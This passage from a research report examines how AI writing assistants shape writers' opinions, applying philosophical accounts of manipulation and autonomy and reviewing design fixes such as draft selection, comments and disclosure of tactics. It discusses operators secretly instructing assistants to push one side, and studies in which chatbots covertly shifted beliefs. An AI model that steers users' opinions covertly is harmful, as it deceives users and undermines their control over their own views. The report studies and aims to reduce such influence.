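It doesn't excuse the operator, however. Some influence is unavoidable, as in the crowded subway car, but that doesn't justify every deliberate use of it. In one of Gorin's examples, a 90-year-old patient demands a treatment that her doctor considers futile. He knows that 90% of patients survive it, but tells her only that 10% don't, because he expects that wording to put her off. She refuses the treatment. A colleague might have used the same words out of habit, with the same result. Both doctors would have told the truth, and both would have had to choose some wording, but only the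 first chose it to change her mind without changing what she knew.

The operator can also avoid influencing users on this particular question. It could have its assistant suggest nothing after "In my view" in an essay about executions, just as Google stopped Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns. In the second 2026 experiment, people who wrote without an assistant didn't move from their earlier positions. This is evidence against the objection that offering no suggestion also influences people, by leaving them with whatever they heard last.

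The objection is right that the harm doesn't depend on whether the bias is called manipulation. An accidental bias could change as many opinions as one secretly ordered, and a person whose vote it changed would have little reason to care that nobody had planned it. The case for finding and correcting the bias therefore doesn't depend on the label either. The label adds a complaint against somebody for treating the writer's opinion as a thing to be moved.

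### Whether a warning that fails makes the influence open

The disclosed version relied on the assumption that a notice would make the influence open. The failed warnings in the 2026 study put that assumption in doubt. One possible explanation is that the influence stayed hidden despite the warning.

The shift in participants' views doesn't by itself show that the influence was concealed, because open influence can be very effective, as the openly persuasive chatbot was in the study by Velez and colleagues. If a friend announces that she will talk someone out of supporting the death penalty, and then does so with good arguments, her success is not evidence of concealment. Some of the warned participants may have read the assistant's arguments, allowed for its bias and still found them convincing.

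Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are targets isn't enough to neutralise manipulation. People would also need to know who is trying to influence them, how and why. A short notice leaves most of this out, while a complete one would be too long for most people to read. A writer who reads "This assistant may be biased" has to guess which way it leans. If she reads "We oppose the death penalty and have set this assistant to argue against it", she learns who chose the side and why, but not how a completion might affect her.

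Even a writer who receives that fuller notice of the operator's plan may know that the assistant is meant to change her mind without knowing that it has. Most people with a biased assistant denied that it had influenced them, and someone who expects to resist a bias may be especially confident that she did. Susser and colleagues define a covert influence as one that a person couldn't easily notice by trying to understand her own decision. A warned writer could easily suspect the assistant but might be unable to tell whether it had influenced her.

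So a notice can end the deception without making the influence fully open. An operator that publishes its instructions in plain words no longer tricks anyone about its purpose, so it is hard to call it manipulative on Noggle's account, even if every user's opinion still moves. On Susser and colleagues' account, it could still be manipulative if it knows that the notice doesn't help people recognise the effect and relies on that. A company that had read the 2026 results and posted a warning mainly to protect itself could not easily claim that it had left the choice to its users.

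Researchers could measure how open the influence is by asking participants who had been warned of the bias to estimate how much the assistant had changed their opinions. If they also recorded opinions beforehand and included a control group, they could compare the average estimate with the average shift. If the two roughly matched, participants would have understood the assistant's effect on them, and the influence would be effective but open. If participants estimated no change while their answers moved by half a point, they would have known about the bias without noticing its effect.

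## Whether a writer can be autonomous about a sentence she accepted

Unlike manipulation, which one party does to another, autonomy is a condition of the person herself. Even a bias that nobody intended could therefore reduce a writer's control over what she thinks.

Suppose a writer types "In my view", and the assistant, following a secret instruction, suggests the sentence about the death penalty and the Eighth Amendment. Without the suggestion, she would have written that courts sometimes convict innocent people, and she had never thought about the constitutional argument. She accepts the sentence, thinks it over that evening and decides that she agrees with it. The question is whether the view it expresses is now her own.

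A writer may be autonomous about a sentence she accepted even if she would have written something else without the assistant. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, nobody creates her values from nothing, so autonomy can only require the capacity to assess them critically. If a friend had mentioned the Eighth Amendment, that would also have changed the essay, and few people would think the writer any less autonomous. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy also depends on her present attitude to the sentence, how she came to hold that attitude, or her relationship with whoever influenced her.

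### Endorsing the sentence

Harry Frankfurt's account is called hierarchical because it involves desires about desires. As course notes from Pomona College explain, his unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire, so he can say that the force moving him is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with the "wanton", who has conflicting desires and doesn't care which one he acts on.

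The writer wants to keep the sentence, and on reflection she wants to be someone who makes this argument. On Frankfurt's account, that is enough for her to be autonomous about the sentence. Autonomy on this account depends only on her present attitudes, so the operator's secret instruction is irrelevant.

On this account, endorsing a sentence takes more than agreeing with it. The participant who accepted criticisms of social media because "they weren't wrong" agreed with them but may not have wanted to say them. Someone who presses tab to finish a paid task and doesn't care whether she means the result resembles the wanton.

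Whether the writer is autonomous about the sentence also depends on which attitude counts as endorsement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains that Frankfurt later spoke of "satisfaction" instead of a higher desire. Gary Watson asks whether the person judges that her action makes sense given her values, and Michael Bratman asks whether her motives fit her policies. Suppose the writer has a policy of using only arguments she could explain to an opponent, and she doesn't know what else the Eighth Amendment covers. She could be satisfied with the sentence and think it worth saying, but still be breaking her policy.

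*Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation* identifies two problems for theories of autonomy, and both affect this one. If a writer's desire is her own only because a higher desire endorses it, something must make the higher desire her own too, and so on without end. Satisfaction stops the regress, because it requires only that she have no wish to change anything. But it makes manipulation harder to rule out. An assistant that had supplied legal arguments for months might convince her that only legal arguments are respectable. She would then endorse the assistant's sentence by a standard that also came from the assistant. Frankfurt was willing to say that it doesn't matter how a person came to identify with her desires, but it is hard to believe that an influence becomes harmless once it is thorough enough to leave her content.

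Gerald Dworkin's version is less vulnerable to this problem. He emphasises a person's capacity to reflect on her desires and change them, and he requires that others have not manipulated the reflection. One completion probably leaves that capacity intact, so on his view the writer has little to worry about unless the assistant gradually makes her worse at reconsidering. But because he also requires freedom from manipulation, her present attitudes are not enough to settle whether she is autonomous about the sentence. This may be why *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) groups Dworkin with the historical theorists Christman and Mele and not with Frankfurt.

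### How she came to agree

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) calls endorsement accounts "static" and objects that they take a person's current values for granted, even though she may have formed them inauthentically. Alfred Mele makes the point with two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann developed her devotion to work herself, while Beth has the same devotion because her dean secretly had her brainwashed to be like Ann. If both endorse their values equally, a static account has to count them as equally autonomous, but Beth seems much less so.

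John Christman's test is whether a person would feel alienated from an attitude if she reflected on how she acquired it. To apply it to the writer, we could show her the log of her session and the secret instruction. She might say the argument is good however she came by it, in which case the view is hers. Or she might feel used and want to delete the sentence, which would mean it had not been fully hers even while she was content with it. We would therefore need to know what she thought beforehand, what the assistant showed her and how she would react to learning about it.

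Buijsman and colleagues suggest a more basic condition, that a person should in principle be able to become aware that her values have shifted. Otherwise she can't judge whether the change fits who she is. Participants in the 2023 experiment might have learned of a shift only from the debriefing, because the assistant had distorted their memories of their earlier opinions. Whether they met the condition depends on what "in principle" includes. Almost any shift passes if being told counts, but many ordinary opinions fail if the person has to notice the shift unaided, because people seldom remember where they picked up their opinions.

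Buijsman and colleagues worry more about shifts that accumulate than about any one sentence. They cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI, then kept making the same kind of error without it. The experiment included only one unaided task, so the idea that such changes build up over years is still a prediction. If they do, changes in a person's values could be harder to reverse than a lost skill, because the person would judge the old values by the new ones and might not want the old ones back.

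The difficulty for historical accounts is specifying which histories undermine autonomy. Beth's brainwashing bypassed her ability to think about her values. The writer read the sentence and considered it, so a rule against bypassing would count her, and nearly everyone else who uses an assistant, as autonomous. A broader rule would rule out too many views. She might have found the same argument in a library book that a campaign group donated to win people over. If she checked the argument and agreed, it would be strange to say that the view could never be hers because of who paid for the book. The best reply is that her history continues after she accepts the sentence. If she reads the Supreme Court's decisions and still agrees, that reading is also part of the history of her view.

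Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, proposes a forward-looking test. Roughly, a changed view is still a person's own if outside input helped her reach a judgement that would hold up under an appropriate range of further questions. Someone might ask the writer why the Fifth Amendment mentions capital crimes if the Constitution forbids executions. If she would abandon her view as soon as she heard the question, the view is not her own by this test.

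Koralus illustrates the danger with a hurried customer on a food delivery site, who would normally choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. A banner shows the most popular dish in the area, and he orders it for fear of missing out, a reason he would reject if he thought about it for a moment. Koralus fears that AI could extend such nudges to every kind of decision, as an "autocomplete for life". Personalised nudges would also be harder to challenge publicly, because each person would see a different one. But Koralus doesn't recommend refusing help, since people who face too many complex choices alone may become unable to act effectively.

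His test is unclear about a biased assistant that happens to supply a good argument. One passage requires only that the input in fact help the person reach a stable judgement, while another also requires the helper to aim at that. The operator aimed only to win the writer over, yet she might still hold her view after considering every question anyone could ask about it. The effect seems to be the better guide to whether the view is hers, while the operator's aim seems to be the better guide to whether she has a complaint against the operator.

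### Her standing towards the operator

Relational accounts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers under feminist philosophy, make autonomy depend partly on a person's relationships with others. On stronger versions, careful private reflection doesn't make a person autonomous about a matter if someone else has unchecked power over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* describes a related idea, that a person who claims authority over part of her life denies that others may exercise power there without her permission. What a person says in her own name seems to be such a part. The writer gave the operator permission to save her some typing, and it used that permission to choose her argument.

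Rini (2023) argues in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* that autonomy is possible only within shared practices in which people give reasons and answer to one another. Rini is concerned with chatbots, whose constant deference may weaken users' self-control, but the idea also applies to completions. A human co-author who proposed the Eighth Amendment sentence would have to defend it if the writer objected, and she could ask whether anyone had paid him to propose it. When she objects to the assistant's sentence, it just offers another. The operator could answer her question, but it hasn't told her there is anything to ask about.

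To apply a relational account, we need to know whether the writer can find out who sets the assistant's instructions, object to them, and turn the assistant off without losing her job or her account. Her views on executions matter much less, which leads to odd results. Suppose an operator could secretly bias its assistant at any time but never does. On a strong relational account, its users lack autonomy, although the operator's power has not affected a word they wrote. A dissident writing from prison is almost entirely in other people's power, yet he may mean every word of his letter. Relational accounts are more convincing about a writer's position as a user than about whether a particular sentence expresses her view.

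Small changes to the story separate the accounts. The table shows whether each would regard her as autonomous about the sentence.

| The writer's situation | Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Historical (Christman) | Relational (strong form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She endorses the sentence and still would if she saw the secret instruction | Yes | Yes | No |
| She endorses the sentence but would disown it if she saw the instruction | Yes | No | No |
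| She asked for arguments against the death penalty, can read the instructions and endorses the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Historical accounts of autonomy seem right about the sentence itself. If a writer would disown it on learning where it came from, she is content with it only because she doesn't know a fact that matters to her. A writer who would still keep it has a good claim to it, though she can resent the operator for secretly choosing what she read.

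### If the assistant is part of her mind

So far this report has treated the assistant as an outside influence on the writer. According to the extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, a tool can literally be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has mild dementia and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, on 53rd Street, in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was there even before he looked, just as someone who had memorized the address would, because he relies on the notebook, always has it to hand and trusts it without checking.

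An assistant that appears whenever she types is readily available, but it meets the trust condition only if she accepts its suggestions without scrutiny. The thesis therefore implies, awkwardly, that the assistant will become part of a careless writer's mind sooner than a careful writer's.

Even if the assistant were part of the writer's mind, its suggestions wouldn't automatically be her opinions. Otto's notebook contains things he had already learned, whereas the constitutional argument was new to her. People also quickly reject many of the sentences their own minds produce. She would still have to endorse the sentence, and the same questions would arise about how she came to do so.

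The extended mind thesis matters more to the charge of intrusion. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, imagine someone changing the address in Otto's notebook to 43rd Street while he sleeps. If the notebook is part of his mind, the intruder has altered one of his beliefs without touching his head. Biasing an assistant that someone already depends on looks similar.

Some secret changes, however, are not intrusions. Clowes and colleagues describe an app that supplies facts about women's basketball. If the manufacturer quietly fixes a bug that had produced wrong answers, it changes what users believe, but they would hardly object, since they wanted correct facts. A wrong address is likewise an error by Otto's own standards. The writer wanted her assistant to predict accurately what she was about to write. If she was about to defend executions, a completion that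 defended them would not have been an error by her standards, even if the operator that told the assistant to oppose the death penalty considered it one.

The intrusion argument also depends oddly on when the operator adds the bias, even though the effect on the writer's essay could be identical. If the thesis is true, adding it after she has used the program for a year alters part of her mind, but building it in before she first opens the program does not, because she hasn't yet come to rely on it.

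Clowes and colleagues suggest that the thesis could also shift responsibility. In their example, a recruiter called Janet relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate. If the system is merely a tool, attention falls on its developer. If it is part of Janet's mind, the decisions look like hers. But the second conclusion doesn't follow if she couldn't have known about the bias. We wouldn't normally blame someone for a decision caused by another person secretly interfering with her brain. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, similarly argue that a device's place in someone's thinking doesn't determine whether it is part of her as a responsible agent.

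### Suggestions that arrive during a thought

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) argue in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* that Otto's notebook is a poor model for AI that produces new text while a person is forming a thought, because the notebook never writes anything itself. Their opening example is a speaker who says that a philosopher's writing is "too …" and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker gratefully accepts it as the word he wanted, although he hadn't produced it.

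They call the AI version of this "midtended cognition", a blend of "intended" and "extended". It occurs when a system's contributions become part of how someone intentionally creates something, and she keeps some sense of being its author. It differs from an extended mind because the system generates its own content, and from conversation because the system isn't an autonomous partner she can negotiate with.

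Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo measure such systems along two dimensions. Depth is how finely the system's contributions mix with the person's, from whole documents down to words, letters and eventually signals in the brain. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written. Asking a chatbot for a complete email is shallow and close to conversation. A completion is deeper because it finishes a sentence the writer has begun.

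Greater width may not protect her. An assistant trained on all her past writing would suggest things she was likely to say, but the company controls that training and could fit the assistant both to her style and to an investor's interests. In the paper's example, a diner hesitates over a wine list, and his AI glasses, which have data on his tastes and his meal, suggest a suitable white. He might well have chosen it himself, but the same is true of two other wines on the list, and the producer of this one had paid for the recommendation.

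This example shows a gap in the endorsement account. The writer would probably have endorsed several sentences that evening, about wrongful convictions, the cost of appeals or the Eighth Amendment. Her approval would show that she found each one acceptable, but not why she ended up with one rather than another, which was the operator's choice. As Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo point out, a person can still feel that she is the author of a text that is not a fully authentic product of her own agency.

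### Which writing to hand over

Danaher argues in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* that no general objection to handing mental work to software succeeds, and that people should judge each task separately. He assesses the effect on autonomy using three conditions from the philosopher Joseph Raz: the person's choice has a rationale she can understand, she has an adequate range of options, and nobody is coercing or manipulating her.

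The writer meets the condition about rationale, because she can follow the constitutional argument. Danaher thinks AI often helps with options, since it can reduce thousands of films or songs to a manageable few. An essay about her own opinion is different, because she didn't have too many arguments to choose from and the assistant showed her only one.

Danaher is also fairly relaxed about outside influence. He notes that churches and states shaped people's choices for centuries, often more restrictively than software does. He advises users to avoid an assistant if the task doesn't involve an overwhelming number of options and they find the company's motives abhorrent. He says people can veto an assistant's influence by relying on their own judgement of whether it makes them happier. That may work for a budgeting app, but it is a poor safeguard against a change of opinion that most people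 don't notice. Danaher was writing in 2018, before the experiments that found this.

The value of doing the work oneself also varies. Danaher discusses the worry that people lose abilities they stop using. In one experiment, people who solved a logic puzzle without on-screen hints were slower at first but later solved it more efficiently and remembered the solution better after eight months. Danaher replies that losing a skill matters only if the skill is important. He found tracking his own spending boring and is glad that his bank's software now does it better. He recommends avoiding assistance when a task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread and the practical benefit is small.

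Personal messages are a harder case. The philosopher Evan Selinger objects that some messages matter because the sender is thinking of the recipient at that moment, so automating them destroys their point. Danaher agrees about some messages but denies that automation is always insincere. Someone who dictates three affectionate texts on Monday for an assistant to send during the week may mean all of them. But he chose the words himself. A person who accepts a suggested "thinking of you" may not have been thinking of the recipient until the phrase appeared on the screen.

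In *AI As A Writing Tool*, the philosopher Levy gives a reason to hesitate before leaving even dull writing to a language model. He often has to summarise a debate he already knows well, and would happily hand this over. But while rephrasing familiar ideas he sometimes notices a connection between them, or finds that he had understood one less clearly than he thought, and this can change the argument of the whole paper.

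The same could be true of the writer. If she had started with wrongful convictions, she might have asked herself whether better evidence would remove her objection, and found that it wouldn't, because she objected to the state killing anyone. By accepting the completion, she may have missed the chance to find out what she thought. The endorsement account doesn't count this as a loss, because she is satisfied with the view she has. But suggestions can also prompt thought. Levy ran his own article through an AI editing tool and rejected almost all of its stylistic changes, though several led him to rephrase the passage himself.

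### When prediction lets people say more

Some people can't realistically write without assistance. Those who can't speak may use devices for augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which some control with their eyes or with a single switch they trigger by twitching a muscle or puffing air. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) reports that such users often write fewer than 10 words a minute, and about 5 on average. At that speed, a 24-word sentence takes nearly five minutes, and by then the conversation has usually moved on.

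Prediction can help a great deal here. Some systems can produce a full sentence from the first letter of each word or from a few keywords. In one line of research, word predictions from language models allowed speeds of up to 30 words a minute. The objection that people lose abilities they stop using hardly applies to someone who never had a faster way to write. Without prediction, she might give up on a joke, a complaint or a detailed explanation because it would take too long.

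Telakivi and colleagues argue that AI devices can create agency as well as undermine it. One of their imaginary users, Reko, has an assistant that plans his day and suggests replies to his friends, until he feels it is making his decisions for him. They observe that people tend to regard a device as part of the person when it helps him act and as an obstacle when it hinders him. An AAC user could experience the same device both ways in one conversation, depending on whether it lets her say what she means.

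The difficulty is greatest when she wants to say something improbable. Dasher, an AAC program, shows the letters of the alphabet as boxes that the user steers towards, and makes likelier letters larger. In an idealised version, the effort of choosing something to which the model gives probability $P$ is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P} \text{ bits,}$$

where one bit is the effort of choosing between two equally likely options. The best general model that Gaines and Vertanen tested was, on average, as uncertain about the next character as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely ones. That comes to about 1.1 bits per character, compared with 4.8 if all 26 letters, the apostrophe and the space were equally likely. Good prediction could therefore remove about three-quarters of the effort.

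A biased model would distribute that saving unequally. If it gave "illegal" a probability of 90% after "the death penalty should be", and "legal" 10%, choosing "illegal" would take about 0.15 bits and choosing "legal" about 3.3, or 22 times as much. But the user could still write "legal" in a few seconds, and she could write any sentence as long as every letter kept some space on the screen.

Whole suggested phrases are riskier. A typist who manages 40 words a minute can reject a 24-word completion and write her own in 36 seconds, but an AAC user would need almost five minutes. Both are free to ignore the suggestion, but the AAC user could reasonably accept a phrase she only roughly agrees with to save that time, so a biased assistant would have far more influence over what she says.

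Words that a model rates as improbable may also be ordinary for her. Gaines and Vertanen note that AAC users' messages can differ from the web pages on which developers train most models, and that real examples are hard to obtain, partly for privacy reasons. The method of extracting letter predictions from a model can also make an ordinary word seem improbable. When someone had typed "yeste", a simple method gave "r" a probability of 0.5%, because the model had been trained on text that divided "yesterday" differently. Gaines and Vertanen's method gave it 99.99%.

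That error would be easy to spot, because the user knows which word she wants. Phrases that are nearly right are harder to deal with. If the exact version would take five minutes, she may send the approximate one, and the person she is talking to won't be able to tell that she meant something else.

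## What changes to the design have been tried

People who depend on suggestions, as some AAC users do, can't protect themselves by ignoring them, and warnings have done little for anyone else. The remaining option is to change the assistant, and researchers and companies have tried changing how the model's text is chosen, how the interface presents it and what the assistant may suggest. Most of their studies measured how writers feel about a text or how readers see its writer, and hardly any measured what the writer thinks afterwards.

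### Choosing a less extreme draft

In their third study, Röttger and colleagues tried to stop assistants from making writers' political opinions seem more extreme. Each of 769 writers responded to three propositions and gave reasons in bullet points, which a model turned into a paragraph for each proposition. For one proposition, the model worked as usual. For another, the researchers added a 113-word instruction in which they told the model that AI assistance tends to exaggerate opinions, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. For the third, they had the model write several paragraphs and used reward models to choose between them.

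Another 2,543 people rated the results. Without any intervention, the assistant made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale than their own paragraphs did. The instruction to avoid exaggerating reduced this to 6.2 points, but the reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Such a small change is a little surprising, because a short hidden instruction was enough to make the 2023 assistant take a side. But avoiding exaggeration is a less clear target than arguing for one side, because the model has to predict how extreme its paragraph will seem to readers.

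Reward models can supply that judgement. A reward model learns from people's ratings of existing texts to predict how they would rate a new one. Developers normally use reward models to train a language model to give answers people prefer. Here, two reward models only selected from the drafts of an unchanged language model. One predicted where readers would place a paragraph on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposition) to 100 (strongly in favour). The other used the bullet points to predict where readers would place the writer's own paragraph.

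For each of ten drafts, the software compared the two predictions:

$$\delta = |s - 50| - |t - 50|$$

Here $s$ is the prediction for the draft and $t$ the prediction for the writer's own paragraph. A positive $\delta$ means the draft is further from the midpoint, and so more extreme. The software multiplied the size of $\delta$ by 0.688 if the draft was more extreme and by 0.448 if it was more moderate, then showed the draft with the lowest result. The weights reflect how many writers in the main study had objected to each kind of distortion.

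If a writer's own paragraph would score 70 and three drafts score 85, 75 and 64, the drafts' penalties are 10.3, 3.4 and 2.7. The software shows the draft that scores 64 because it has the lowest penalty, although the one that scores 75 is slightly closer to the writer's position.

The formula compares how extreme the texts are, but not which side they support. A draft scoring 30 is as far from the midpoint as the writer's 70, so it would receive no penalty even though it argues the opposite case. This probably rarely mattered in the study, because the model was working from the writer's own reasons, but a commercial product would need a separate check that the draft is on the writer's side.

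Choosing drafts this way reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, or by about 55%. But writers then preferred the assistant's paragraph to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, perhaps because they liked the flattering effects of the usual drafts. The method also weakened three effects the researchers had not targeted. The assistant's boosts to how confident and how clear writers seemed each shrank by about 27%, and its boost to how knowledgeable they seemed shrank by 17%.

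A company that judges its assistant by how often people accept its text would therefore see the more faithful version as worse. Röttger and colleagues expect developers to have little incentive to build a more faithful assistant unless the trade-off can be avoided. But lower acceptance isn't purely a loss, because if an assistant stops making people sound more certain than they are, some of them will reasonably decide that their own paragraph was good enough.

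The study measured how readers saw the writers. Milder drafts might also change writers' own attitudes less, but it provides no evidence either way.

### Short suggestions and comments

Other researchers have changed how people receive the model's help rather than the model itself. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built an editor that makes suggestions only when the writer presses a button. It shows a single sentence in grey, which she can ignore or accept up to the next punctuation mark. They had 176 people write an email without AI, a project proposal with the assistant, and a cover letter with the same kind of suggestions from a "coach" called Emma.

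People felt less ownership of the assisted texts than of the email, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale for the proposal and 0.85 for the letter. The assistant supplied about 30% of the words in the assisted texts, close to the 31% in the 2023 logs, where suggestions appeared without being requested. The tasks differed too much for a precise comparison, but there is no sign here that making people ask for text greatly reduces how much of it they use.

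Some of the fall in ownership may come from the tasks themselves, because no participant wrote a proposal or cover letter without the assistant. The experiment also had no version with longer or unrequested suggestions, so it can't show whether this design protects ownership better than an ordinary one.

For half of the participants, the assistant imitated the writer's style from a sample. This restored 0.43 points of their sense of ownership and raised the share of AI text by about five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a benefit, since people could use more help while still feeling that the text was theirs. With a biased assistant, it could be harmful, because people would take more of its arguments and have less sense that the arguments came from outside.

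Another approach is to offer comments instead of ready-made text. In *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), 22 students revised sample exam essays with AI feedback, which appeared either in a chat window or as comments attached to particular passages. When correcting grammar and style, students pasted an average of 199 words at a time from the chat and 35 from the comments. They changed 22.5% of the document with the chat and 6.8% with the comments.

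The students also felt more in control with comments, but found them much more mentally demanding, rating the demand at 80.7 out of 100, compared with 51.8 for the chat. Lou and colleagues consider this effort useful because it comes from deciding whether to make each change. The effort also gives busy people a reason to go back to the chat.

A tool called Writor avoids giving students text they can copy. It sets goals for a revision and discusses the draft, much as a tutor in a university writing centre would. In *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked 30 writing teachers, tutors and AI researchers to review it. The reviewers generally thought its approach to feedback was at least as good as that of commercial chatbots, but they did not assess its effect on students' opinions.

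Comments can be as one-sided as completions. For example, an assistant could ask, "Have you considered whether executions violate the Eighth Amendment?" If biased scanning explains the attitude shift, this question could change the writer's opinion because it brings to mind the same argument a completion would. If self-perception explains it, the question might change her opinion more than a completion would, because she would have to write the sentence herself and could hardly attribute it to the software.

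### Showing writers how much they borrowed

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tried to make the assistant's influence visible. In their main experiment, 47 people wrote about a short story, with AI help on one of two tasks. On the analytical task, the AI provided a complete answer. Seeing it raised the proportion of distinct words that people's texts shared with it from 10.4% to 12.8%. On the creative task, the AI provided points and a proposed structure, which made no detectable difference to shared wording. This suggests that people borrow less from an outline, although the difference between the tasks could also explain the result.

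They then built an editor with bars that rise as a draft becomes more similar to the AI text the writer has consulted. Only four students tried it. One worked to lower the bars, which is presumably what the designers hoped for, but another looked at the panel and concluded, "I could rely more on it".

The bars measure only how closely the draft resembles the AI's text, and a larger study finding that they reduced borrowing wouldn't change that. Someone who rejected every completion but came to share the assistant's opinion could see low bars throughout and take them as proof that the assistant hadn't influenced her.

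Explaining how the software works can also backfire. *From Use to Oversight* reports an experiment in which 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant designed to sometimes suggest grammatical errors. Some watched a video on how to use the assistant, while others watched one that also explained how it works. The second group found the assistant easier to use but submitted letters with more errors. The researchers suspect that understanding the system made people trust it too much. If so, a page explaining how language models predict words could make writers less alert to slanted suggestions.

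### A rule against stating the writer's feelings

The As-If Machine helps people write a story about their own life in a possible future, such as a day when a cyberattack disables satellites. Its assistant offers a short completion when the writer pauses. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that early users disliked it when the assistant described their thoughts or feelings, for example by completing "I was" with an emotion they didn't feel. The researchers therefore instructed it to continue the story without describing either.

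The rule seems to have affected the writing as intended. In the experiments that followed, participants used words such as "feel" and "worried" much more than the assistant did, while the text they accepted from it mostly described settings and events. But the researchers tested the rule only informally and never ran an experiment without it, so its separate effect is unknown.

The rule doesn't prevent attitude shifts. People who wrote about the satellite attack ended up 0.67 standard deviations more supportive of satellite cybersecurity than people who used the same system to write about something unrelated (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.82). With a story about cuts to science funding, the difference was 0.10, which could be due to chance. The researchers aimed to influence attitudes and told participants the general scenario beforehand, so this isn't evidence of deception. It does show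 that an assistant can help change someone's opinion without stating the new opinion for them.

Neither participants' sense of control over the story nor the amount of AI text they accepted was related to their attitudes afterwards. This evidence is only correlational, but it is a reason not to assume that a design protects people's opinions just because they feel in control.

Under this rule, an assistant presumably couldn't suggest anything after "In my view", since almost any continuation would state what the writer thinks. It could still help her with a story about a prisoner who is found to be innocent the day after his execution.

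### Limits on what the assistant may suggest

A company can also block certain suggestions entirely. In 2018, Google stopped Gmail's Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns. This method is reliable because English has only a few such pronouns and software can find them with a list. But Gmail also withholds the pronoun when the right one is obvious.

No list could cover every slanted argument. A filter that blocked "death penalty" would stop the Eighth Amendment sentence but might miss one about "killing by the state", and it would also remove harmless suggestions. Losing all help with political subjects would be a serious setback for someone who writes five words a minute.

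Model developers have set broader rules. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells them not to influence people in ways that bypass their reason, and by default to offer balanced information on contested political questions. Operators may turn off this default for some purposes, such as debate practice, but may not have the model manipulate users against their interests. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda, including by emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others.

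These rules suit conversations better than completions. A chatbot can explain both sides of an issue in a long answer, while a 24-word completion usually has room for only one. The completion is also in the writer's voice, so a model could treat a one-sided sentence as help expressing her opinion rather than as a statement of its own.

Even in a conversation, advice with balanced wording can favour one side. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compared the advice that models gave to users who leaned in opposite directions on the same question. In some cases, both users received the same even-handed framing, but judges rated both replies as leaning towards the side that the model picked when forced to choose. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested also slanted posts despite instructions to preserve the user's meaning. A developer therefore has to measure which way the text leans to confirm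 that its rules work, rather than rely on reading the rules or checking that the output sounds neutral.

### Which designs reduce the attitude shift

Among experiments with writing assistants, the list of arguments in the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues comes closest to a design that reduces the shift, but it gave people no help with writing sentences.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports the largest reduction in influence. It tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics while a chatbot tries to change the user's belief. People moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale when they saw these disclosures, compared with 15.3 points when they didn't. After adjusting for differences between topics, the reduction was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

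Warnings about biased completions failed, and the disclosures may have succeeded because they pointed to a particular tactic as the user encountered it. But an accurate legal argument in a completion may involve no recognisable tactic, even if the operator selected it to change the user's mind. Participants could also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find when they saw the agent's messages labelled as manipulative. An operator who had secretly biased an assistant would be unlikely to install a tool that exposed the bias, so users would need an independent one.

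The table separates effects on attitudes from other results.

| Design | Main result | Cost or drawback | Effect on the user's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that choose a draft (Röttger and colleagues) | Opinions exaggerated 55% less | Preference for the AI's text fell by 10 points | Not measured |
| One sentence at a time, on request (Zhang and colleagues) | Less effort than writing alone | Less ownership than writing alone | Not measured |
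| Suggestions in the writer's style (Zhang and colleagues) | Ownership rose by 0.43 points out of 7 | 5 points more AI text | Not measured |
| Comments attached to passages (Lou and colleagues) | More control, fewer words pasted | Much higher mental demand | Not measured |
| Live similarity bars (Welzel and Vincent) | Students noticed their borrowing | One felt free to borrow more | Not measured |
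| No statements of the writer's feelings (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | Feelings came mostly from the writer | Never tested separately | Shifted clearly on one of two topics |
| Disclosure of tactics in a chat (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*) | No effect on confidence in beliefs | Depends on detecting the tactics | Shift fell from 15.3 points to 3.3 |

### Proposals that still need testing

Some writers ask for more control over when help arrives. Those interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) associated ownership with optional suggestions, the final say and a way to turn the assistant off. Showing suggestions only on request would make them optional and let writers finish a thought before reading a suggestion. This might prevent much of the reactive writing that Bhat and colleagues observed.

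But the evidence so far is discouraging. In the hiring experiment, phrases about Jennifer appeared only when evaluators pressed a key, yet they still changed how evaluators described her. The researchers had, however, required every evaluator to look at some of the phrases.

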